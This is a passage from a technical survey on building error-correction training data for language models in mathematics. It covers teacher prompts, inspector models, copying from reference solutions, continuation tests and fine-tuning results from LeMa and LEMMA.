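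The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the same message led the model to correct only 12% of 178 steps that really were wrong. The model may have just repeated itself most of the time. Mao and colleagues' figure, however, is probably too pessimistic for mathematics, because they designed the tasks so that the agents could not check the accusation, whereas a teacher can check whether 152 − 100 is 52.

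Mathematical proofs are harder to check, and even a strong model wrongly flags some correct ones. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 flagged errors in 33 of 153 correct olympiad proofs (22%) and 22 of 130 correct university-level proofs (17%), but accepted only 8 of 197 wrong olympiad proofs. A teacher this biased towards finding errors would damage many correct solutions if researchers didn't check the answers first.

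Correction data usually avoids the worst of this because the researcher has already selected solutions with wrong answers, so the claim that they contain an error is nearly always true. But the answer key may be wrong, and a teacher that can't find the real error may mark a correct step as wrong, as GPT-4 did with the photos.

Because of both risks, the prompt should let the teacher report that it found no error. The prompt in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) has the model first compare the final answer with the standard one. If they agree, the model marks the solution as correct and leaves every other field empty. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* uses two wordings. One states that the answer is incorrect and requires a step number. The other is for cases where the model's own check only suggests an error, so it says "likely incorrect" and accepts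 0 for no error. SuperCorrect's "if error detected" is weaker because the teacher can indicate that it found no error only by leaving something out.

"Unresolved" is for solutions whose answer is known to be wrong but whose error the teacher can't locate. Without this option, the teacher has to guess. The solutions discarded this way are probably the hardest ones, so the remaining data will lean towards easier mistakes. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with a version that lacks the option, so the argument for it relies on the evidence about false alarms.

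### Stepwise querying: correcting the teacher's own draft

A teacher can also correct its own work. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, address a practical problem with commercial models, which may show only an answer and a brief solution while keeping their detailed reasoning hidden. Yu and colleagues obtain a fuller solution by asking about each step separately:

1. The teacher writes a candidate answer and a short list of steps.
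2. For each step, a new query gives the teacher the problem, the candidate answer and the whole list. It asks for a full explanation of that step only.
3. The prompt warns that the draft may be wrong. The teacher has to derive the step from the problem before comparing the result with the draft, check conditions such as missing cases, and propose a correction if something is wrong.
4. The researchers put the expanded steps in order, include the corrections that hold up, and discard solutions with unresolved contradictions.
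5. The student trains on the problem and the finished solution.

Their example is the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2, for which the draft gives x = 3. If the teacher only has to explain this answer, it can substitute 3, find that the equation holds, and stop. If it has to solve the equation first, it gets |x − 1| = 2, which has two solutions, 3 and −1. The draft's answer was correct but incomplete, and a teacher that only explains an answer can easily miss this kind of error.

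Students trained this way outperformed students trained on a single full explanation from the same teacher in all 16 combinations of teacher, student and test. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 75.3% for the single explanation and 70.9% before training. The stepwise version both uses several queries and asks for independent derivation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Splitting the steps further did little to make the explanations more useful.

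Stepwise querying does not produce correction traces in the usual sense, because the mistakes are the teacher's, the student never sees them, and the process doesn't depend on the student's errors. Each query also runs without the results of the others, so a correction to step 2 can't carry over to step 3 until the researchers assemble the parts. That would be a serious problem when correcting a student's solution, where later steps carry forward the first error.

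The instruction to derive the answer before comparing is still worth borrowing. Yu and colleagues cite work by Lee and others finding that telling a model to justify a given answer was a major source of harm to the training data, separate from letting it see the answer. A teacher with a reference solution is in a similar position. It also sees the student's wrong step, and working out the result first should make it less likely to accept that step or to object to a sound one.

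### A composite prompt

The following prompt combines these choices. It asks for one repaired step and assumes that the researcher has a reference solution and has already selected a wrong final answer.

| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Here are a problem, a reference solution and a student's solution in numbered steps. The student's final answer differs from the reference answer. | States only what the researcher knows. The reference could be the one that is wrong. |
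| 2. Go through the steps in order. Work out what each step should give before comparing it with what the student wrote. | Borrowed from stepwise querying. It discourages the teacher from working backwards from the answer. |
| 3. Find the first step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. If a step correctly uses a wrong earlier result, the error is in the earlier step. | Defines the first error and guards against late locations. |
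| 4. Use the reference only to check your results. Do not mention it or take from it anything you have not derived. | Keeps the benefit of the reference and discourages copying. The student will not see the reference when it solves problems. |
| 5. Rewrite that step only. It must follow from the student's earlier steps and keep the student's method. | Preserves the valid prefix. For a method like LeMa's, the line would ask for the rest of the solution too. |
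| 6. Choose a status: "repaired"; "no error", if every step is right; "unresolved", if you cannot tell which step is wrong; or "method fails", if no repair can keep the student's method. Unless the status is "repaired", leave the other fields empty. | Gives the teacher three alternatives to inventing an error, and tells the researcher why a repair is missing. |
| 7. Return a JSON record with the fields status, step, quote, cause, goal and repair. | Lets a program read the result without interpreting prose. |

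Farrag's results suggest asking the teacher to find errors and fix them in separate queries, since asking for a fix raises the number of false alarms. For solutions already known to have wrong answers, the effect is probably too small to justify a second query. For unchecked solutions, it would be safer to ask first whether there is an error and where.

Here is a new problem to try it on. A tank holds 300 liters of water. A gardener uses a third of it on Monday and a quarter of what is left on Tuesday. How much water remains? The reference solution is 300 × ⅔ × ¾ = 150 liters. The student writes:

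1. Monday's use is 300 / 3 = 100 liters.
2. That leaves 300 − 100 = 200 liters.
3. Tuesday's use is 300 / 4 = 75 liters.
4. That leaves 200 − 75 = 125 liters.
5. The answer is 125.

A good record would look like this. It is a handwritten illustration, not the output of a particular model.

| Field | Content | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Status | repaired | The error is clear and the method works. |
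| Step | 3 | Step 4 is the first to give a wrong amount of remaining water, but its subtraction is right. |
| Quote | "Tuesday's use is 300 / 4 = 75 liters." | A program can check that these words really appear in step 3. |
| Cause | The quarter applies to the 200 liters left after Monday, not to the original 300. | Names the misreading. "The calculation is wrong" would be false, because 300 / 4 is 75. |
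| Goal | Find Tuesday's use from the amount left after Monday. | Says what the step is for without giving the number away. |
| Repair | A quarter of the remaining 200 liters is 200 / 4 = 50, so Tuesday's use is 50 liters. | Uses the 200 from step 2 and leaves the final subtraction to the student. |

A teacher that relied too much on the reference might have replaced step 3 with 300 × ⅔ × ¾ = 150. That is correct, but it makes steps 1 and 2 pointless and doesn't tell the student what went wrong. If the student fails this way on nearly every attempt, the researcher could add a request for a second method or a check, as Zhu and colleagues do for persistent failures.

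Before using such a prompt on thousands of solutions, a researcher can test it on a few dozen that are known to be correct, each paired with a deliberately wrong reference answer. The teacher should return "no error" for all of them. If it returns "repaired" for any, it has invented an error, and the share of these cases shows roughly how often it will do so when the answer key is wrong.

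## Checking the teacher's corrections before training on them

A teacher's correction can end in the wrong answer, mark a correct step as wrong, or reach the right answer using a result the teacher never derived. A student trained on such corrections learns their faults too, so researchers check the corrections first. The table lists four checks, starting with the one that usually takes the least effort.

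| Check | Usual scope | Cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer filter | Every correction | Almost nothing, since a program compares two answers | Right answers with a faulty step or a false explanation |
| Human rating | A sample, often about 50 | Hours of skilled reading | Anything outside the sample |
| Inspector model | Every correction | At least one more model query per correction | Errors that the teacher and the inspector both miss |
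| Continuation by the student | Every correction | A new ending from the student for each repair | Bad repairs from which the student reaches the right answer anyway |

Human rating comes second only because people read a sample. If they read every correction, it would cost far more than the other three.

### The final-answer filter

An and colleagues kept a correction only if its final answer matched the answer key. The share of corrections that pass is also a rough measure of the teacher's ability. On MATH, GPT-4 reached the known answer for 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and only 8.0% of its own (217 of 2,696).

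These figures are from 2023, and the teacher had no reference solution, so a current teacher would do much better. They also don't prove that a model is especially bad at correcting itself, because GPT-4's own errors came from problems that are hard for GPT-4, and its success rate fell sharply from the easiest MATH problems to the hardest. In a fairer test, GPT-4 would correct its own and LLaMA's wrong solutions to the same problems. Even the 37.5% may have depended little on the student's work. GPT-4 could solve 42.5% of MATH problems from scratch, so it may often have solved the problem again and presented the result as a correction.

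The filter also skews the data towards easier problems. An and colleagues collected more wrong solutions at each higher level of difficulty, but the number of successful corrections rose and then fell.

A correction can also reach the right answer through faulty steps. Experts working for Zheng and colleagues checked 1,700 solutions with right answers, written by 12 open models. They found errors in 3.5% of the solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. These were ordinary solutions by fairly weak models, so a strong teacher's corrections probably contain fewer errors. But the error rate rose with difficulty for all 12 models, so a researcher who moves to harder problems should expect a filter based on final answers to miss more faulty corrections.

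### Human rating

Before producing corrections in bulk, An and colleagues rated 50 of GPT-4's corrections to LLaMA-2-70B's errors on GSM8K. They judged 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. The good corrections were slightly inconsistent with the student's earlier steps, while the poor ones blamed the wrong step or gave an unreasonable explanation. The final-answer filter had already removed corrections with wrong answers, so 8% of those that passed it were still poor, even on easy problems. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. Rating 200 would narrow that to about 5% to 13%.

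A small sample is enough to rule out a bad teacher. An and colleagues rated 20 corrections by GPT-3.5-Turbo, found that nearly half were poor, and used GPT-4 instead. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 of the corrected student solutions that their models had written with access to the reference. Most models got more than 93% right, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math got only 69.6% right, although it was very good at solving problems. Two people rated 30 of the 90 and agreed closely.

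On harder problems, people need more time and agree less. Zheng and colleagues employed annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and showed them reference solutions. They had up to five annotators check each solution and kept it only if three agreed on the first error. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 67% of those for grade-school problems and 48% of those for the hardest set.

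In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 200 olympiad-level solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. This took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. A researcher can have people rate a few hundred corrections to marble problems, but rating as many corrections to olympiad proofs would hardly be practical.

### A second model as inspector

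Yang and colleagues use another model, the *inspector*, to read every correction. It compares the correction with the problem and the reference solution. If it finds a fault, it sends that part back to the teacher for revision, up to three times. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the inspector, the share of correct traces rose for every teacher:

| Teacher | MATH, no inspector | MATH, with inspector | GaoKao, no inspector | GaoKao, with inspector |
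|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.4% | 98.8% | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 99.2% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 98.2% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 98.7% |

GaoKao is a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. On MATH, the inspector removed six out of every seven faulty traces from GPT-4o. The cheap teacher with an inspector beat the best teacher without one on both sets, so adding an inspector may save money if its queries cost less than a better teacher's.

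These percentages are less reliable than they look, because Yang and colleagues don't say in their account of the comparison who or what judged the traces. If the judge was o1-preview or a similar model, the inspector's approval would show only that it was consistent with itself. All three teachers also scored 100% on GSM8K without an inspector. Those scores may be accurate, since the teachers had the reference solution, but An and colleagues' reviewers found 4 poor corrections in 50 on the same kind of problem, so the judging may have been lenient.

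Circular grading of this kind is common. In another test, Yang and colleagues treated o1-mini's corrections as correct and had o1-preview compare the student models' corrections with them. A student could score lower for a valid repair that o1-mini didn't produce, or higher for repeating o1-mini's mistake. Shen and colleagues used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to diagnose errors, look for copied steps and, in one experiment, grade final answers.

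A model can easily compare a final answer with a key and will rarely get it wrong. Judging whether an explanation is true is harder, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If both also see the same reference, they may both accept an unjustified step. An inspector from a different developer should help, but the researcher still needs some human labels to measure how accurate the inspector is.

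Problem-solving scores are a poor guide to choosing a model to check the teacher's corrections. Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between whether a model solved a problem and whether it found the error in a student's solution to it.

### How well models find the first error

Several sets of human-labeled solutions test how well a model locates errors. Zheng and colleagues measure the percentage of faulty solutions in which a model names the exact first error and the percentage of error-free solutions that it passes. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, called F1, which is low if either percentage is low, so a model that approves everything scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and o1-mini averaged 87.9. On the grade-school part, o1-mini scored 93.2.

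*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that on the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of the errors but passed only 79.3% of the correct solutions. If it were used to check a teacher's corrections, it would reject some good ones. Qwen2.5-32B passed 98.5% of the correct solutions but located only 45.9% of the errors, so it would let bad corrections through.

Scores fall steeply on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues used the same measure on their set of olympiad solutions, most of which are proofs or other open-ended answers. GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on Zheng and colleagues' problems. Weak models score low because they mark nearly every step as correct.

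GPT-5 scored much higher, 89.5, when it only had to judge whether a solution contained any error. This suggests using an inspector to accept or reject a correction, and trusting it less when it proposes a different location for the error. However, GPT-5 had written some of the solutions, so its scores partly reflect checking its own work.

*CatchBench* (2026) tests whether newer models can identify the step that was the decisive mistake in records of tasks that AI agents failed. GPT-5.5 identified it in 45% of cases, and repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45% to 50%. These figures serve more as a warning about long, messy reasoning than as an estimate for GSM8K or MATH, because the records are unlike mathematics solutions and the test cuts each step to 1,500 characters. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the search for the first error to the sciences and formal and informal logic.

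A researcher could also train a small model as a checker, but it would need good labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatically generated labels did very badly on Zheng and colleagues' problems, and the best one was trained on a large additional set of labeled steps. For proofs, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead has a model rewrite the proof as separate modules and then verify each one, so that a single query doesn't have to cover the whole argument.

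The idea that finding errors is the hard part goes back to Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, but the best model, GPT-4, found it 52.9% of the time.

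Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location. It rewrote the faulty step, trying up to eight times to get something different, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this from a location chosen at random. The table shows how many wrong answers became right:

| Task | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
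| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Giving the model the true error location corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as giving it a random one, and turned the same number or fewer right answers wrong. But "can correct them" is generous, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. These correction rates come from PaLM 2, which found at most about 25% of the mistakes, while the 52.9% comes from a different model.

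The later benchmarks support half of the 2023 finding. Models now locate errors fairly reliably in school mathematics, but still not in olympiad proofs or agent records. The benchmarks don't test whether models can fix the errors, so we don't know if fixing them is still easier than finding them.

### Steps copied from the reference

Showing the teacher a reference solution raises its success rate, but some of the rise comes from copying results out of the reference. Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems four times. It was right 71.7% of the time without help and 99.2% of the time when shown the worked solution and answer. The second figure fell to 75.8% when they excluded right answers that used a necessary result from the reference without deriving or checking it anywhere in the response. On AIME 2025, the three figures were 67.5%, 98.3% and 73.3%.

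Some of the copying was explicit. In one counting problem, the model's output went from questioning why a certain number was 56 to accepting it "since the reference solution says this is the case". In another, the output described the argument as very confusing but still used the reference's answer of 902.

The test shows that 28 of 119 right answers, nearly a quarter, contained a copied result, and a filter that checks only the final answer would have accepted them. The 75.8% figure doesn't mean that the reference taught the model almost nothing, because the filter also excludes responses that copy a step the model could have derived. Shen and colleagues also didn't apply a similar filter to the unaided answers, some of which may contain unjustified steps. The judge was a model, although it assessed each response twice and the team reviewed disagreements.

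A much stronger teacher would probably copy less often, since it can derive more of the steps, but when it does copy, the copying can be hard to spot. In the tank problem from the previous section, the reference answer is 150 liters. A teacher could repair the faulty step by writing that 200 liters remained on Monday evening and 150 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's use was 50. The number is correct, and the student can finish the problem from there. But the repair depends on the final answer, which the student won't have when it solves a new problem.

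An inspector that compares this repair with the reference would find no discrepancies. It would be better to give the inspector only the problem, the student's valid prefix and the repair, and ask it to derive every number in the repair from the problem and prefix. A second query could then use the reference to check that the result is correct.

### Letting the student continue

A one-step repair has no final answer to filter on, so Shen and colleagues have the student finish the solution:

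1. Keep the valid prefix, put the repair in place of the faulty step, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the student write a new ending. It sees the problem and the repaired text, but no reference solution or explanation of the error.
3. If the new ending reaches the right answer, accept the repair.
4. If it doesn't, have the teacher find and repair the first error in the new text only, then repeat from step 2. Earlier repairs stay as they are.

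Unlike the other checks, this one also tests whether this particular student can use the repair. Even an elegant step is of little use as training data if the student can't follow it.

In the trial with Qwen3-1.7B from the previous section, the totals after one, two and three repairs were 51, 85 and 95 of 100 attempts. The student's weights didn't change during the trial. The problems were fairly hard for the student, since it had failed each of them once in an earlier screening.

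A single round rejects many repairs that are probably sound. Of the 49 attempts that failed after the first repair, 44 later succeeded with that repair still in place.

The test can also accept a repair that did nothing, because a retry sometimes succeeds without one. If each retry independently had a 30% chance of success, which is Qwen3-4B's rate on other problems, retries alone would recover 30% of attempts after one round, 51% after two and 66% after three. These figures are only illustrative, because a student that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again, but they make the 95% much weaker evidence that the repairs work.

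A right answer doesn't prove that the repaired step was right, because the student may notice a bad step and correct it later in the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model read the continuation and mark the earlier step as incorrect if the later text had to fix it. Test results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that the problem matters. Math-Shepherd, a checker trained on labels from such continuations, averaged 31.5, while one trained on human labels averaged 56.5. The two started from different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

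In a more careful version, the student would write several endings from the repaired step and several from the valid prefix alone, and the researcher would keep the repair only if it raised the success rate. With four endings of each kind, the student would write eight times as much text as for a single continuation, but the comparison would separate the effect of the repair from luck.

Shen and colleagues also trained students with and without the test. On three contests of 30 problems each, the 1.7B student averaged 35.00% before training, 40.56% after training without the test, and 44.17% after training with it. At four attempts per problem, the 3.6-point difference between the trained students is 13 more correct answers out of 360, ten of them on AIME 2025.

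The comparison exaggerates the value of the test, because removing the continuation also removes the second round of repairs. A version with the test but only one repair, which is a closer comparison, averaged 41.94%, or five more right answers than the version with no test. Allowing three repairs gave 42.78%, a lower score than with two, even though more attempts recover with three. The test probably helps, but a good part of the 3.6-point difference may come from the second repair, and differences this small could easily change with another set of problems.

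### From 1,000 wrong solutions to usable traces

A researcher can use the figures above to estimate roughly how many usable traces they will get. The first column below follows LeMa (2023), with GPT-4 rewriting the rest of each solution to a MATH problem. The second follows the 2026 method, with one-step repairs, a reference solution and up to two rounds.

| Stage | Rewriting the ending, 2023 | One-step repairs, 2026 |
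|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solutions that reach the known answer | 375 | 850 |
| Faulty or copied traces among them | 30 | 200 |
| Usable traces | 345 | 650 |

The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- **Answer keys:** All of them are correct. Zheng and colleagues' experts found no error in fewer than 1% of solutions marked wrong, so this matters little.
- **Faulty traces in 2023:** The 8% that An and colleagues' reviewers found on GSM8K also applies to MATH. It is probably higher there. At 19%, the number of usable traces falls to about 305.
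- **Copied traces in 2026:** The teacher copies as often as Qwen3-4B did, in 28 of 119 cases. A stronger teacher that writes only one step should copy less, so this part of the estimate is probably too pessimistic.
- **Other faults in 2026:** There are none. This is too optimistic, because some wrong repairs will pass the continuation test.

The columns help estimate how many teacher queries each method needs, but they don't show which method is better, because they differ in teacher, student, problems and access to a reference. The 2023 method needs 1,000 teacher queries, or about 2.9 per usable trace. The 2026 method needs up to 1,490, or about 2.3 per usable trace, because 490 attempts go to a second round. It also needs up to 1,490 new endings from the student.

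Adding an inspector to the first column shows how many good traces false alarms can remove. An inspector as accurate as DeepSeek-V3.2 was on grade-school solutions would catch about 24 of the 30 faulty traces but also reject about 72 of the 345 good ones. That would leave 279 traces, with 2% faulty instead of 8%. Losing three good traces for every bad one removed is acceptable if wrong solutions are plentiful. If they aren't, a person could read the 96 rejected traces and put the good ones back, which would take about a quarter of the work of reading all 375.

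## Fine-tuning a student on correction traces

After checking the teacher's corrections, researchers can use them for supervised fine-tuning, as An and colleagues did with LeMa in 2023.

### What the student reads and writes

For the marble problem, the input consists of an instruction to correct the solution, the problem, the four steps ending in 180, and the words "Incorrect Step:". The target names step 3, explains that the first jar is missing, and continues to 260. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower a quantity called the *loss*:

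loss = −Σ log p(cₜ | problem, wrong solution, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the correction, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given everything before it. The loss is low when the student assigns the teacher's correction a high probability. The wrong solution appears only to the right of the bar, so its tokens add nothing to the loss.

An and colleagues mixed the corrections with ordinary solutions, whose instruction was instead to solve the problem step by step. Some of these solutions came with the problem sets, and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

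| Problem set | Supplied solutions | GPT-4's solutions | Corrections | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 24,948 | 12,523 | 28% |
| MATH | 7,500 | 12,509 | 6,306 | 24% |
| CSQA | 0 | 10,536 | 7,241 | 41% |

The baseline students trained on the ordinary solutions alone. In the main experiments, every student trained for 2,000 updates of 96 examples each, or 192,000 examples counting repeats. On GSM8K, the baseline students went through their training set about six times, and the LeMa students went through theirs about four times. The corrections therefore mostly replaced repetitions of ordinary solutions.

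The tests measure only how well a student writes ordinary solutions, so training on corrections could raise its score only if practice at correcting solutions also made it better at writing them.

### LeMa's results

The table shows each student's accuracy without and with corrections in its training data. SVAMP and ASDiv are other sets of arithmetic word problems, and An and colleagues used the GSM8K training data for both.

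| Student | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP | ASDiv | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 → 83.5 | 23.6 → 25.0 | 80.3 → 81.6 | 80.7 → 82.2 | 84.2 → 85.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 → 77.9 | 19.7 → 20.8 | 71.9 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 77.7 | 83.1 → 84.0 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 → 71.7 | 19.1 → 20.4 | 67.4 → 72.0 | 73.9 → 74.4 | 78.1 → 80.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 → 65.7 | 12.2 → 12.6 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 67.8 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 81.9 |
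| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 → 54.1 | 8.7 → 9.4 | 53.0 → 54.1 | 63.8 → 65.5 | 76.9 → 78.8 |

All 25 scores rose, by 1.7 points on average. These gains are small compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-2-70B scored 56.8% on GSM8K before any of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions added about 25 points, and including the corrections added two more.

A gain of 2.1 points on GSM8K is only about 28 of the 1,319 test problems, so a single gain of that size could be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain gains in all 25 results, although they aren't independent, because three of the five columns use the same training data.

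A bigger concern is how An and colleagues chose which scores to report. They saved a copy of the student (a *checkpoint*) every 100 updates, tested all 20 copies and reported the best. This inflates all the scores in the table and favors the method whose scores fluctuate more. To address this, they also report the average of the best three checkpoints. For LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K, this average is 81.3% without corrections and 83.4% with them, the same gap as between the best checkpoints. On this measure, every student gains at least 1.3 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH.

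This reply shows that the gains don't depend on one lucky checkpoint per student. But the three best checkpoints were also selected by their test scores, and each student's three come from the same training run. More convincingly, An and colleagues also tracked LLaMA-2-70B throughout training and found that adding corrections clearly improved it. Repeating the training with the examples in a different random order would be stronger evidence still, but they report no such repeats.

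Two models that already specialized in mathematics also improved on GSM8K after fine-tuning on corrections. MetaMath-70B rose from 82.3% to 85.4%, and WizardMath-70B from 81.6% to 84.2%. These gains are harder to interpret because the starting scores are those published by the models' developers, and no comparison student got the same extra training without corrections. On MATH, MetaMath-70B gained only 0.3 points.

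### How much of the gain comes from the corrections

LeMa students train on more examples than the baseline students, and their targets are slightly longer. Their problems are also harder on average, because every correction starts from a problem that some model got wrong. Any of these differences could raise their scores even if learning from mistakes had no effect.

An and colleagues tested these explanations on GSM8K:

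- **Number of examples.** They removed 13,000 ordinary solutions from the LeMa data, so that both kinds of student had about 32,000 examples.
- **Choice of problems.** They took the corrected solution out of each correction and added it to the baseline data as an ordinary solution. Both kinds of student then had about 45,000 examples covering the same problems.
- **Amount of text.** The LeMa data still contained about 7% more target text, so they added further GPT-4 solutions to the baseline until both had 5.8 million tokens.

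The second control is especially useful because the baseline students get GPT-4's right answers to the same hard problems and lack only the wrong solution and the explanation of what is wrong with it. With equal numbers of examples, LeMa still did better for four of the five students, all except LLaMA-2-7B.

An and colleagues report the third control for two students:

| Student | Original baseline | Baseline with equal text | LeMa |
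|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9% | 64.2% | 65.7% |

More ordinary data closed a third of the gap for the larger student and almost half for the smaller one, leaving about 1.5 points in each case. When An and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B another million tokens of ordinary solutions, it reached only 82.2%, so the baseline seems to have been close to its limit. This is good evidence that the corrections contain something useful that more GPT-4 solutions do not. However, the controls cover only GSM8K, so the extra data could explain some or all of the gains on MATH.

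Across the five tests, An and colleagues' 7B student gained 1.4 points on average, the 13B and 34B students gained 2.4 each, and the 70B student gained 1.5. These results give little support to their conclusion, drawn from the LLaMA-2-7B exception, that stronger models learn more from mistakes. The exception may reflect the model's small size or just noise from a single training run.

They also looked for signs of how the corrections help, using *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. For each problem in the correction data, they subtracted the perplexity of the right solution from that of the wrong one. The difference was larger for LeMa students than for baseline students, which suggests that LeMa students had become less likely to make these mistakes. But the LeMa students had trained on those corrections, so they had already seen the right solutions. Measuring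 the same difference on new problems would be a fairer test.

### Whether the student needs the error's location

For LLaMA-2-70B, the explanation and the corrected solution in the training data mattered more than the identification of the incorrect step, and the CSQA results fit this pattern. Answers to CSQA questions have no clear sequence of steps, so An and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to identify an incorrect one, and all five students still gained between 0.9 and 2.7 points.

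The explanation and the rewrite still reveal where the error is, so it would be wrong to conclude that a student can learn to correct errors without learning to find them. A proper test would remove all information about the error's location, for example by rewriting the whole solution from step 1 and explaining the mistake without mentioning a step number.

The tests also measure only how well the student solves new problems, so a student could score well without having learned to find errors in a finished solution. Removing one field at a time helps decide what to put in the training data, but it provides very little evidence about whether LeMa students can find mistakes.

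### Why low-rank training absorbed few corrections

LeMa's main results come from QLoRA, which gained much less than full fine-tuning when An and colleagues added new problems. This surprised them, because earlier work had found that low-rank training can match full fine-tuning in large models. They suggest that corrections are different because they are auxiliary data, which train the student on a different task from the one it is tested on. Transferring the benefit to problem solving may require larger changes to the weights than QLoRA allows. The two methods also used different learning rates and training lengths, so the gap may not be due to QLoRA alone.

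A controlled study points to the same conclusion. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early, as if the marble student wrote "The total is" before working out the third jar. A program can insert such a mistake into a correct solution, follow it with a marker meaning "go back", and then give the right step. Because the program generates them, all the errors and corrections are exactly as intended, which a teacher model can't guarantee.

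Ye and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of text. Those whose training solutions included mistakes and corrections trained on fewer problems but performed better. Accuracy rose from 78% to 94% on one set of problems that needed 23 operations, although the training problems had needed at most 15. In that experiment, the program had a 50% chance of inserting another mistake at each step.

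Models trained on many mistakes still made few of their own. When the program inserted mistakes at a rate of 20%, the models went back to redo a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Excluding the mistakes from the loss made little difference to accuracy. Ye and colleagues point out that the correct step is still the most likely continuation at every point at this rate, so a model that outputs the most likely continuation will write it.

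They then took a model that had trained only on error-free solutions and tried to add the skill afterwards. These are the average accuracies across all their tests, with mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8% |
| Error-free solutions, then LoRA on solutions with corrections | 85.2% to 92.9% |
| Error-free solutions, then full fine-tuning on solutions with corrections | 96.9% |
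| Solutions with corrections from the start | 96.2% |

The LoRA result depends on the rank of the added matrices. The lowest rank hurt performance the most, and the best setting gained about a point. The LoRA training was about as long as the original training, so lack of data doesn't explain this. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as much text as the original training, and a model that trained on corrections for the same total length did about equally well.

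Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them. With a tiny adjustment, the model trained on error-free data could detect with 99% accuracy whether the quantity it had just named could be calculated yet. But when Ye and colleagues used this detector to make the model try again after each mistake, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about two points, and the model often made another mistake. PaLM 2 showed the opposite pattern in tests by Tyen and colleagues: it was poor at finding errors and somewhat better at fixing them. However, Ye and colleagues had only one kind of error to detect and trained a detector specifically for it.

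Ye and colleagues suggest that a model has to revise its internal calculations after a mistake, and that learning to do this requires large changes to the weights. They strongly discourage teaching error correction by fine-tuning. That advice goes too far for most students in use today, because the models in their experiments were trained on no corrections before fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary language model's pretraining data probably contains many, including solutions in which other models correct their own mistakes. Fine-tuning such a student might only need to strengthen existing behavior. The results are still a good reason to try full fine-tuning before deciding that a set of corrections is useless.

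### Putting the mistake and the correction in one solution

LeMa treats correction as a separate task with its own instruction. Pan and colleagues' method, LEMMA, instead trains students on solutions that contain a correction, much as Ye and colleagues did. The input is the problem alone. The target contains, in order, the valid prefix, the first wrong step, a phrase such as "Wait, something seems off", an explanation, and either a repair or a fresh start. The student therefore practices the task it faces at test time and can correct itself partway through an answer.

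The most informative baseline is a student trained on fresh solutions by GPT-4o, which also wrote the corrections. Each training set had about 89,000 examples, averaging 620 tokens for the fresh solutions and 623 for the corrections. The table shows the scores with fresh solutions first, then with corrections. The last column includes GSM8K, MATH and five other mathematics tests.

| Student | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven tests |
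|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 72.1 → 79.2 | 31.8 → 38.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.8 → 80.4 | 45.5 → 50.6 | 65.2 → 70.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0 → 80.8 | 30.9 → 34.5 | 54.7 → 60.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 83.8 → 87.4 | 53.6 → 62.9 | 73.7 → 77.2 |

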